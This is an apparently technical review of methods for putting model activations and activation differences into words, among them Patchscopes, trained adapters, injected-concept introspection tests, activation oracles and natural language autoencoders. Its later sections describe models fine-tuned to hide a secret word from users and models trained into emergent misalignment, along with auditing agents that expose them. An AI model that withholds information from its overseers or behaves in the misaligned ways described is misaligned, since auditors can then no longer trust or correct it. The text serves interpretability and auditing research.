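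$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

where $h_i^\ell$ comes from layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of the source prompt and goes into layer $\ell^*$ and position $i^*$ of the target prompt. The function $f$ may leave the vector alone, multiply it by a scale $\alpha$, or transform it in some way learned from data. The researcher therefore has to choose two layers, two positions, a scale and the wording of the target prompt, and can also use a different model for the second run. The logit lens is the case in which the vector goes in unchanged at the last layer, so that only the output matrix is left to act on it.

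The kind of answer depends on the prompt's wording. "The capital of X is" can be used to get one attribute, and "Tell me facts about X" to find out which entity the vector represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked for descriptions to track how a model processes the last word of "Alexander the Great". Across successive layers, the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. On twelve tasks extracting facts or common-sense attributes, their method did significantly better than trained probes on six and about as well on five of the others.

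They also point out that, after the replacement, the remaining layers of the second run can add information that the vector did not contain. If a vector identifies Paris and nothing more, the model may still describe it as the capital of France, because it can retrieve that fact during the second run. A correct description therefore shows that the model can get from the vector to the description, but not that the vector contains everything in the description.

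### Why differences are harder to describe

Most of these experiments used full hidden states. A difference vector lacks the large shared component $s$, so the layers that process it receive an input unlike any in training.

The injected vector's length is also arbitrary, as Tuomi's "boring" and "dull" prompts showed. Many transformers normalize a vector before each layer uses it, but then add the layer's output to the original, unnormalized vector. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the injected one. If the injected vector has length 2, its cosine with the sum is only 0.20, so after a single layer the sum points mostly in the direction of that layer's output. If it has length 100, the cosine is 0.995, and the layer has hardly changed its direction. This is probably part of why the scale matters so much in practice.

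Making a difference vector orthogonal to another direction shortens it further. In Xenos and colleagues' skewed dataset, the projection left a vector about half as long. If the model describes the vector differently after the projection, the change in length may be the reason. A researcher should therefore rescale the projected vector to its original length and inject it again before concluding that the projection removed some meaning.

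### Choosing the scale

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, studied this problem for directions from sparse autoencoders, which also lack the shared component and have no natural length. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", replaced the vector at X in layer 2 with the direction, and varied its scale. At low scales the model gave a range of contradictory explanations, and at high scales it gave generic ones, such as a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific". The best scale differed from one feature to another.

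"Orthogonal Difference Vectors" tests two ways of choosing the scale without knowing the correct answer. The first, self-similarity, is the cosine between the feature and the model's layer-16 state at the end of the prompt. It should be high if the model has picked up the feature, but it keeps rising after the explanations have become generic. The second is the entropy of the first word of the model's answer, which often has a local minimum near the best scale but tends to be lowest at scales that are too small. A weighted difference of the two ranked the best scale in the top three much more often than either measure alone.

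Kharlapenko and colleagues compared the self-explanations with labels that GPT-3.5 had written after reading texts that activate each feature. They examined 100 features for which a language model had judged the two to disagree. Under a forgiving standard, which accepted explanations that gave a word's general meaning without identifying the word, only the self-explanation was correct for 33 features and only the GPT-3.5 label for 9. Under a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. GPT-3.5 was a weak model by then and had seen only a few texts per feature, so its labels were a weak baseline.

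The model had trouble explaining features that depend on spelling. One feature responded to words beginning with "Char", but the model gave explanations that each suited a single word, such as "charity" or "charming", and a reader could hardly work out the pattern from them. Asking the model to repeat X four times worked better. Two prompts can also differ only in spelling or capitalization, and asking the model what the difference means may then produce a plausible answer about something else.

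*Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) came closer to describing differences. It used the output of a layer's feedforward network, which equals the hidden state after the network acts minus the hidden state before. The subtraction cancels whatever the two states share, but both states come from the same input, so it doesn't contrast two texts.

The states before and after usually produced sensible descriptions, but their difference almost never did until Jacobi and Niv scaled it up. Too large a multiplier, however, distorts the result. For the end of "Red Hot Chili Peppers" at layer 5, a multiplier of 3 gave "Chemical Compound", 9 gave "Rock band" and 12 gave "Band from California". For "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales", the unscaled difference gave a description of the car company Tesla, and the scaled-up one gave a royal title for a woman.

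In a larger test, they tried multipliers from 1 to 15 at each of seven layers and counted a description as successful if its semantic similarity score reached 0.3. Amplification did much better than the ordinary method. But a multiplier of 1 is the ordinary method, so the best result from several multipliers can't be worse, and each extra attempt adds another chance of a lucky match. With an unknown vector, we have no correct answer to compare against, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording alone that "Chemical Compound" is wrong.

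### Training an adapter

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this tuning with training. They left the language model unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small function that transforms the vector before it enters the prompt.

Their main experiment used 49,637 topics from a list of important Wikipedia articles. For each topic, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the prompt "Tell me about [topic]." and recorded the layer-19 activation at the last token before the reply. They subtracted the average activation over all topics, as Lindsey had done for single words, and scaled the result to length 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 6 to 20 descriptions of each topic.

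The adapter's output replaced the placeholder's embedding in a prompt that asked for its meaning. During training, the researchers adjusted the adapter to raise the probability of a correct description. They compared several forms, including

$$f(h) = Wh + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(h) = \alpha h + b.$$

The first, a full-rank adapter, has a matrix $W$, which gives it about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. The second, a scalar affine adapter, has one scale $\alpha$ and one bias vector $b$, which give it 4,097.

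A separate model scored each description of a topic that was not in the training set by measuring the description's similarity to every topic in the collection. The correct topic ranked first for 93.7% of vectors with the full-rank adapter and 79.4% with the scalar affine adapter. The same procedure without training reached 1.3%, and random guessing would reach about 0.002%.

These figures use the best rank among six descriptions, each made at a different scale. A researcher with an unknown vector couldn't tell which description was best, because that requires knowing the correct topic. Results from a single description at the scale used in training are therefore a better guide to practical use. In that setting, the full-rank adapter ranked the correct topic first for 82.9% of vectors, and the untrained method did so for 0.04%.

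The descriptions do more than repeat the prompt. When Pepper and colleagues asked about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", all five descriptions of the resulting vector mentioned backpropagation or automatic differentiation, although the prompt contained neither term. But the results vary between models. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the full-rank adapter reached 52.6% and the scalar affine adapter only 8.3%, even with six attempts.

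### What the bias contributes

Pepper and colleagues also trained adapters on labelled sparse-autoencoder features and compared them by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability the model gives to each token of the correct label. The loss was 4.83 with no adapter, 4.54 with a learned scale, 1.79 with a scale and a bias, and 1.62 with the best adapter. Adding the bias accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The probability of a typical label token rose from 0.8% with no adapter to 1.1% with the scale, 17% with the scale and bias, and 20% with the best adapter.

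Since $b$ is the same for every vector, it can't carry information about any particular one. It can still greatly reduce the loss by making the model write in the style of the training labels. To see what $b$ does alone, the researchers injected a vector of zeros, so that $f(0)=b$. An adapter trained on one set of features gave "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". The Llama adapter trained on Wikipedia topics described the Russian composer of the opera *Eugene Onegin*, and a Qwen adapter described a 1960s British rock band. A vector of zeros contains no information about these subjects, so a specific, confident description is not evidence that a vector contains what the description mentions.

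In another experiment, they trained a scalar affine adapter on the same feature labels, written in capital letters. At a scale of 0.5, all the descriptions were in capitals, but at 5.5 only 1.4% were. For a feature related to event handling in code, the smallest scale gave a vague statement about the assistant explaining something, a scale of 1.3 gave "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING", and 5.5 gave a remark about a preposition. The scale therefore sets the balance between the bias, which supplies a format and a default topic, and the vector, which supplies the specific content. If the scale is too small, the description is generic, and if it is too large, the model no longer treats the vector as something to describe.

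The 85% figure is a share of the loss and doesn't mean that 85% of the descriptions' content comes from the bias. The bias makes the vectors readable but doesn't distinguish between them. If the adapter ignored its input, every vector would get the same description, which could be the best match for only one topic. The scalar affine adapter's 79.4% must therefore depend on the vectors.

The capital letters and the Russian composer suggest that $b$ does something more specific to the task than restoring the shared component that the subtraction removed. The adapters in the comparison either had no bias or learned one, so the experiment didn't test how well adding the average hidden state back would work.

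Adapters also work best on the kind of vector they were trained on. The table gives the share of topics ranked first. For sparse-autoencoder features, it gives the share of texts that activated the feature, among those written to match a description of it. All the vectors come from Llama-3.1-8B models, and the features come from the Llama Scope collection.

| Adapter | Topics | Features |
|---|---|---|
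| None | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Scalar affine, trained on topics | 79.4% | 39.3% |
| Full-rank, trained on topics | 93.7% | 22.1% |
| Scalar affine, trained on features | 8.7% | 46.1% |

The full-rank adapter did best on topics but did worse on features than no adapter. Pepper and colleagues relate this to how many dimensions each set of vectors covers. More than 90% of the variance among the topic vectors lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, whereas the features cover nearly the whole space. A matrix $W$ fitted to those 200 dimensions has had little training on the rest.

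### From topics to differences

If $v(x) = h(x) - m$ is a topic vector, where $m$ is the average over all topics, then the difference between two topics is

$$h(x_1) - h(x_2) = v(x_1) - v(x_2).$$

The average cancels, so the difference is one topic vector minus another. An adapter trained on single topics has never received a vector with a topic subtracted from it, and none of its training labels has the form "X rather than Y". It might name the first topic and leave out the second, or name something else that happens to lie in that direction. Pepper and colleagues did not test the adapter on differences between two particular inputs.

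Closely matched inputs are a harder case because their difference, like the hot-dog one, need not resemble any encyclopedia topic. Scaling every vector to length 1 also discards the size of the difference. Two nearly identical prompts give a tiny vector made up mostly of incidental detail, but after scaling it is as long as the vector for a large, meaningful difference. The result with the vector of zeros suggests that the adapter's description of it would sound just as confident.

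There is some evidence that adapters can work beyond their training data. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues took 500 questions of this kind and asked for descriptions of the full hidden states, with nothing subtracted, at every layer and across the positions of the prompt. With the scalar affine adapter, trained only on topic vectors, at least one description included the unstated link (Plato in this example) for 91.0% of questions, compared with 56.4% without training.

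The 91.0% depends on many attempts, since the researchers generated ten descriptions for each combination of layer and position. Among questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the missing link, compared with 0.38% without training. Someone who did not already know to look for Plato would have to pick him out from thousands of descriptions. The limitation that Ghandeharioun and colleagues described also applies. If a hidden state identifies only *The Republic*, the model may supply Plato while writing the description, and the match would then be no evidence that the original run used him as a step towards Athens.

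A direct test for difference vectors would use pairs of inputs with a known contrast, reverse each vector's sign, and check whether the model then describes the opposite side of the contrast. It would also need difference vectors from two rewordings of the same prompt, for which the model should report no meaningful difference.

### Adding the vector while asking about it

The other method adds the vector to the prompt's hidden states instead of replacing them. The sum still contains a shared component, so it should matter less that the vector lacks one. But adding the vector also steers the model, and a steered model tends to write about the vector's concept whatever the question is.

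To separate the two effects, Lindsey told a Claude model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials Lindsey added a concept vector from just before the question to the end of the answer, and on control trials added nothing. A vector for "bread" should make words about bread more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

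With vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals had high false-alarm rates, and the base models Lindsey tested did no better with an injection than without one.

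To test whether the vectors simply made the model more inclined to agree, Lindsey added them during unrelated questions to which the answer was normally no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. It also seems unlikely that the model claimed to detect something because that was the easiest way to talk about the concept. The detection rate was 18% in 50 trials even when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

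The prompt's setup matters a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had identified an injected concept.

Random vectors had to be much longer to produce any detections, and even then they produced only 9 in 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at an appropriate strength. For both random and reversed vectors, the model named words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made these up, but nobody can check because nobody knows what the reversed vectors mean.

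Lindsey also tried difference vectors from two particular inputs, and these are among the few direct examples of a model describing such a vector. Given the "all caps" vector, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. The association is reasonable, though the two prompts differed in capitalization, not volume. These examples are less informative than the success rates for single words because Lindsey chose the prompts and strengths by hand.

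### Detecting a vector and naming it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. Llama's ranges were 4% to 32% for detection and 1% to 13% for naming. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could still be several percent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts.

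Control trials without an injection can't rule out that the vector itself makes the model say yes, whatever the question. Lederman and Mahowald therefore added vectors while asking similar questions to which the answer was clearly no. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even in one of the settings where this problem was small, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It detected its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers at that layer, so some of the effect remained, but a yes is less informative than the lack of false alarms in control trials suggests.

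Of the 4,733 incorrect concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Both models' mistakes tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the content of a vector, their mistakes should tend to be related to it, such as "cake" in place of "bread". Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when just asked to name a word, so the answer appears to be a default, like the composer that the adapter described for a vector of zeros.

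Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify it, and that they name the right concept because the vector steers their output. When they stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the vector had been added at the middle or later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, which appeared after about 12 words. Correct names took about 15 words at the earliest layer they examined and 43 at the latest. This is consistent with the vector gradually pushing the text towards its concept. At the earlier layers, however, Qwen mentioned the right concept about as often after the injection had stopped, so some of the vector's effect must have persisted from the prompt.

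A name produced by steering can still be useful to someone who only wants to read a vector, because the name depends on the vector. But this method is no more direct than adding the vector to an ordinary prompt and seeing what the model writes about. If Qwen answers "apple" when given an unknown difference vector, that answer doesn't identify the vector.

Training can improve on these results. *Training Introspective Behavior* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to name injected concepts it had not been trained on. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning produced significantly better descriptions of internal features than untrained methods did.

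## Verbalizers trained on activations, tested where the answer is known

Pepper and colleagues trained only a small adapter, but other researchers train the describing model itself, making it an activation verbalizer. One kind learns from questions and answers about activations. Another, the natural language autoencoder, learns to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Both can produce incomplete or false descriptions, as *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes, so the most useful tests are those where researchers already know the answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct tests of this kind on difference vectors.

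### Questions and answers about activations

In LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, a language model receives activations and a question about them and learns to give the right answer. Nobody can label an activation by looking at it, so, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the researchers use a "control prompt" to give the original model a known attribute and then record its activations. A commercial language model writes the control prompt and the matching questions and answers.

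In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models of that name on a much wider range of tasks, using about a million examples. Of these, 64,000 came from Pan and colleagues' dataset, where the control prompt might tell the model to act like a pirate and the question might be about the assistant's tone. Another 336,000 were yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. This task needs no labels because the text supplies the answer.

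An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will describe. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h_i$ at the placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h_i$, so if the two are at right angles, their sum lies at 45 degrees to each. Difference vectors therefore don't need the scale tuning that untrained methods require. But this rescaling discards the size of the difference, as Pepper and colleagues' adapter also does.

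Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to withhold information. One set consisted of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The researchers told each model to reveal the word, and it did not. They then gave its activations to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. The oracle received whole hidden states rather than differences, and it had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

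At 21% accuracy, most answers were also wrong, and the oracles had not been trained to express uncertainty. The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident explanation about memorable brand names.

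### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Question-and-answer training works only on activations for which researchers can get a right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this requirement with the natural language autoencoder. Its verbalizer describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens, and its reconstructor predicts the original activation from that description alone. A more accurate prediction means the description contains more information about the activation.

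The verbalizer is a copy of the original model that receives the activation in place of a word. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the verbalizer's description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map turns its hidden state at the last token into the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this hidden state is not the original activation, because the model has read a description of the activation instead of the original text.

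Blasi Núñez and colleagues write the reward for a description $v$ of an activation $z$ as

$$r(z,v) = -\frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert N(z) - N(\mathrm{AR}(v))\big\rVert^2 = -2\big(1-\cos(z,\mathrm{AR}(v))\big),$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(v)$ is the reconstruction and $N$ rescales a vector to length $\sqrt d$. The second form follows because the squared distance between two vectors of that length is $d + d - 2d\cos$. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, $-0.2$ for a cosine of 0.9, $-2$ for an orthogonal vector and $-4$ for the opposite direction. It depends only on direction, so the autoencoder ignores length, as the oracle does.

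In each training step, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while the reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had to give both parts supervised training, because an untrained copy of the model produced nonsense when given an activation as if it were a word. For this training, they had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text leading up to each activation by listing the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, including the text's genre. The style of these summaries persisted through the later training.

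Because ordinary activations share a large component, a reconstructor could get a high cosine similarity by always returning the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The reward does not require a description to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

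The reconstruction reward is an even weaker check on descriptions of difference vectors. Suppose the shared component $s$ makes up 80% of a typical activation's squared length, and a difference vector contains only the remaining part, $c$. Even if the description captures $c$ perfectly, a reconstructor trained on ordinary activations will probably return something like $s + c$. The cosine between $s + c$ and $c$ is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45, so this perfect description gets a reward of $-1.1$.

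Subtracting one reconstruction from another avoids the problem, because $s$ cancels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to build a difference vector from text. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one. When they added the result to the model's hidden state at the line break, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. The experiment is some evidence that a difference between two descriptions can correspond to a difference the model uses, though it turned text into a vector, and reading an unknown vector requires the reverse.

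### Word analogies

Blasi Núñez and colleagues wanted to know whether descriptions follow the arithmetic of the vectors. They used the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the same kind of analogy that Mikolov and colleagues had used for word vectors. For "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", the composed vector is

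$$h(\text{Greece}) + h(\text{Baghdad}) - h(\text{Athens}),$$

and the test is whether its description contains the word "Iraq".

They ran each model once on each of 905 words and combined the hidden states into 30,176 analogies, about 44% of which concern world capitals. They did this at the word itself and at three later positions, and generated four descriptions of each vector. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that named the target.

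| Model | At the word | Start of the assistant's turn | Last line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 | 53.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.5 | 73.5 | 14.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.5 | 84.3 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.7 | 92.9 | 87.2 |

At the remaining position, the token that names the assistant's role, the descriptions almost never mentioned any of the words.

The descriptions at the word's position almost never mentioned the subtracted word ("Athens"), but 27–34% mentioned the first added word ("Greece") and 45–78% the second ("Baghdad"). "Athens" and "Greece" are closely related, so the difference in how often they were mentioned suggests that the sign of each term matters. Unlike Mikolov and colleagues' search, the verbalizer could repeat the words in the question.

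The target might still have come up only because it is associated with one of the added words. A verbalizer that writes about Baghdad may go on to mention Iraq. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first looked only at descriptions that mentioned neither added word, and 91–95% of these named the target, a higher rate than overall. They also had the verbalizer describe the state for "Baghdad" alone and kept only the analogies where this never produced the target. The composed vector still gave the target in 77–82% of descriptions. At the later positions, both results held only for Llama. Some of the smaller models' correct answers at those positions seem to have depended on the second added word.

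A composed vector is not the same kind of thing as a bare difference, however. If we write each hidden state as $h_i = s + c_i$, then

$$h_2 + h_3 - h_1 = s + c_2 + c_3 - c_1, \qquad h_2 - h_1 = c_2 - c_1.$$

The composed vector keeps one full copy of the shared component, as an ordinary hidden state does, while the bare difference keeps none. If the analogy held exactly, so that $h_2 - h_1 = h_4 - h_3$, the composed vector would be $h_4$, the hidden state for "Iraq", and the verbalizer would be describing the kind of activation it was trained on. A high score could therefore mean mostly that the model's hidden states fit the analogy.

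Blasi Núñez and colleagues first predict that $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_3 - h_4$ should get similar descriptions, which would test bare differences. They then rearrange this prediction into the analogy form. The two forms are equivalent for the vectors, but they may not be for a verbalizer trained only on ordinary activations, and the researchers expect bare differences to be unfamiliar input.

### The same text in two models

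The same researchers tested bare differences by comparing two models instead of two inputs. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, usually to give it a particular skill or behaviour. If $h_p^{\text{orig}}(x)$ is the hidden state of the original model at position $p$ of a text $x$, and $h_p^{\text{ft}}(x)$ is that of the fine-tuned model, the difference is

$$\delta_p(x) = h_p^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_p^{\text{orig}}(x).$$

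The second model began as a copy of the first, so their hidden states still use roughly the same coordinates and can be meaningfully subtracted. Both models read the same text, so its words, length and format cancel to the extent that the models represent them the same way. The shared component should mostly cancel too. The remaining difference is what fine-tuning changed, and researchers who know the training goal also know what a good description should mention.

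An autoencoder trained on the original model might not work on the fine-tuned one. To check this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave it whole hidden states from fine-tuned models and measured how well it rebuilt them. For Taboo versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the fraction of variance explained was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than for the original model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret word. Llama's hidden states had also moved furthest from the original's on those prompts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, the original autoencoder was unusable. This test covers light fine-tuning and whole hidden states, and it does not show that the verbalizer can describe the difference.

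### The Activation Difference Lens

The main earlier method for reading such differences is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It needs no trained verbalizer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, took the difference at the middle layer, and averaged it separately at each of the first five tokens. They then read each average in three ways:

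- They decoded it with the logit lens.
- They placed it in a prompt, as in Patchscopes, and recorded the most likely next tokens. A language model chose the scale.
- They added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model answered 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They used the largest strength at which the answers were still coherent.

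One version of Qwen2.5-7B had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The tokens from its difference vector included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, the model answered the request for a joke with text about cat-themed coffee. For another version, trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

Minder and colleagues applied the lens to 33 fine-tuned models. Of these, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played Taboo, and one was the cat lover. A language model that knew the goal of the training judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens to be relevant to it, depending on the group. These percentages come from the best position for each model, chosen with knowledge of the goal.

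A test with an auditing agent comes closer to real use. The agent, based on GPT-5, received the tokens and the steered answers but no hint about the training. It could also send a few prompts to both models before guessing the purpose of the training. A second language model graded the guess from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had found the broad topic. With five prompts, the agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. An agent that could only question the models scored at least 2 for 39% and at least 4 for 1%, even with 50 prompts. The difference vectors therefore contained information that was hard to get by talking to the models. The Taboo models were an exception, because their answers openly stated that they were playing the game.

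The agent works from all the evidence at once, so its grade does not measure how accurate any one reading is. It can ignore irrelevant tokens and test its guesses by querying the models.

### Recovering secret words

Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave bare differences to the autoencoders' verbalizers. For each of their four original models, they used 20 Taboo versions, each with its own secret word. They ran the original and each Taboo version on 20 neutral prompts that never mentioned the word, and generated four descriptions of the difference at every position. They counted a prompt as a success at a given position if any of the four descriptions there contained the secret word.

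The verbalizers recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence about bare differences than the analogies provide, because the shared component was mostly gone and the verbalizers had never been trained on differences. Performance did not systematically improve with the size of the original model. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B peaked higher than the one for Gemma-3-12B, and the one for Gemma-3-27B peaked higher than the one for Llama-3.3-70B.

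The best positions came before the user's prompt, in the fixed system prompt and the tokens that mark the start of each turn. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so at these positions it is the same no matter what the user asks. The 20 prompts therefore give only one difference vector per position, and the success rate tends to be either very high or very low. Within the user's prompt, success rates were lower, mostly under 30%, but fewer of the fine-tuned models scored zero.

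An auditor can look for a secret word without writing a special prompt or letting the fine-tuned model generate anything. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend inspecting several early positions, because a word missing from the description at one position usually appears at another. However, a word is also more likely to appear by chance when there are more descriptions.

To find out how often that happens, they counted how often the descriptions for each model mentioned the other models' secret words. Such mentions were rare for most words, which suggests that the descriptions reflect the particular fine-tuning. The main exception was "book", which in Qwen appeared in 40% of the readings for models with a different secret word. Each reading consists of four descriptions of the same vector. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser extent.

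Even if "book" appeared in every reading for the model hiding it, finding it would multiply the odds that "book" is the secret word by only $1/0.4 = 2.5$. Without the comparison, "book" would have looked like one of the method's best results. It is similar to Qwen's default answer of "apple" in the injection experiments. Blasi Núñez and colleagues advise comparing any description of a difference with descriptions for other fine-tuned models.

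They also searched for signs that a model was hiding something, using a list of terms such as "hint" and "secret word". These terms appeared most often at positions in the system prompt, and mostly not at the positions that gave the secret word. The researchers suggest that when one concept dominates a difference vector, a short description may not have room for the other concept. This evidence is weaker because a language model wrote the list, and the result depends on which terms the list included.

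### Training on differences

If verbalizers struggle with differences because they have never received them, further training should help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning for the two smallest models, with 30% of the examples taken from Taboo differences and 70% from analogies. They divided the 20 secret words into six for training, seven for choosing settings and seven for the final test. Their new reward was

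$$r = r_{\text{rec}} + \alpha\, m,$$

where $r_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction reward and $m$ is 1 if the description contains the correct word and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$, naming the word is worth as much as raising the cosine by 0.5. The training is no longer unsupervised, since the researchers have to know the right word.

On the seven test words, the average share of descriptions of Qwen's differences that mentioned the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Gemma had less varied training data, because its Taboo examples all came from a position before the user's prompt, where each fine-tuned model supplies a single difference vector. It improved mostly on words that the verbalizer already recovered occasionally.

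A verbalizer could raise its score by mentioning more common nouns, so the researchers repeated the comparison across models. In Qwen, mentions of the wrong test words stayed mostly below 2%. If a word appears in about 36% of the descriptions for its own model and 2% of those for others, seeing it multiplies the odds that a description is of that word's model by 18. Training introduced a false alarm, "snow", which appeared in up to 12.6% of the descriptions for some other models. "Flag" and "flame" remained hard to recover.

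The size of the bonus mattered a lot. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Qwen's verbalizer wrote about secrets and guessing games for nearly every Taboo difference at almost every position, but named the secret words hardly any better in the end. All the Taboo models play the same game, so a description of the game may earn some reconstruction reward whatever the word is. With $\alpha = 2$, training was unstable.

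The improvement extends to new secret words, but the test models had learned the same game as the training models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not test whether the trained verbalizer also improves on other kinds of fine-tuning. They also did not apply it to differences between two sentences in one model, apart from the analogies, which keep the shared component.

### Three misaligned models

A change in behaviour is harder to score than a secret word, which a description either contains or does not. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Such training can produce emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects.

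They used Minder and colleagues' auditing agent to compare three methods: the Activation Difference Lens, an Activation Oracle they trained for Qwen2.5-7B, and the original autoencoder without training on differences. The agent had to work out the goal of the fine-tuning from each method's output alone. In a fourth condition, it received no such output but could send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Under the published rubric, an answer gets a 2 for roughly the right topic and a 3 for also hinting that something is wrong with the training, or for saying that the model is misaligned. A 5 requires the topic and a clear statement that the training was unsafe and may have made the model misaligned. Each grade in the table is the average of five runs.

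| Fine-tuning | Difference lens | Oracle | Autoencoder | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Dangerous sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The agent learned more from each of the three methods than from asking questions. Their ranking is less certain because there are only three models, and the oracle did best on finance but worst of the three methods on medicine. The repeated runs show how much the grades vary for the same fine-tuned model, but not how the methods would rank on new models.

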